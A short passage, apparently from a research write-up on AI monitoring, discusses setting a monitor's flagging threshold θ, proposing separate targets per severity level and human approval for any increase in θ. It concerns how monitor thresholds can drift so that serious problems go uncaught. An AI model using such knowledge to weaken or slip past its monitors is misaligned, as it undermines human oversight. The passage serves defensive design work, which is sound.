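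CARED's separate cutoffs for each cell type suggest a partial defence. The developer could set a separate target for each level of severity, so that catching trivial problems doesn't offset missing serious ones, although the serious category would then have very few labels. A simpler precaution is to let the update lower θ automatically but require a person to approve any increase.
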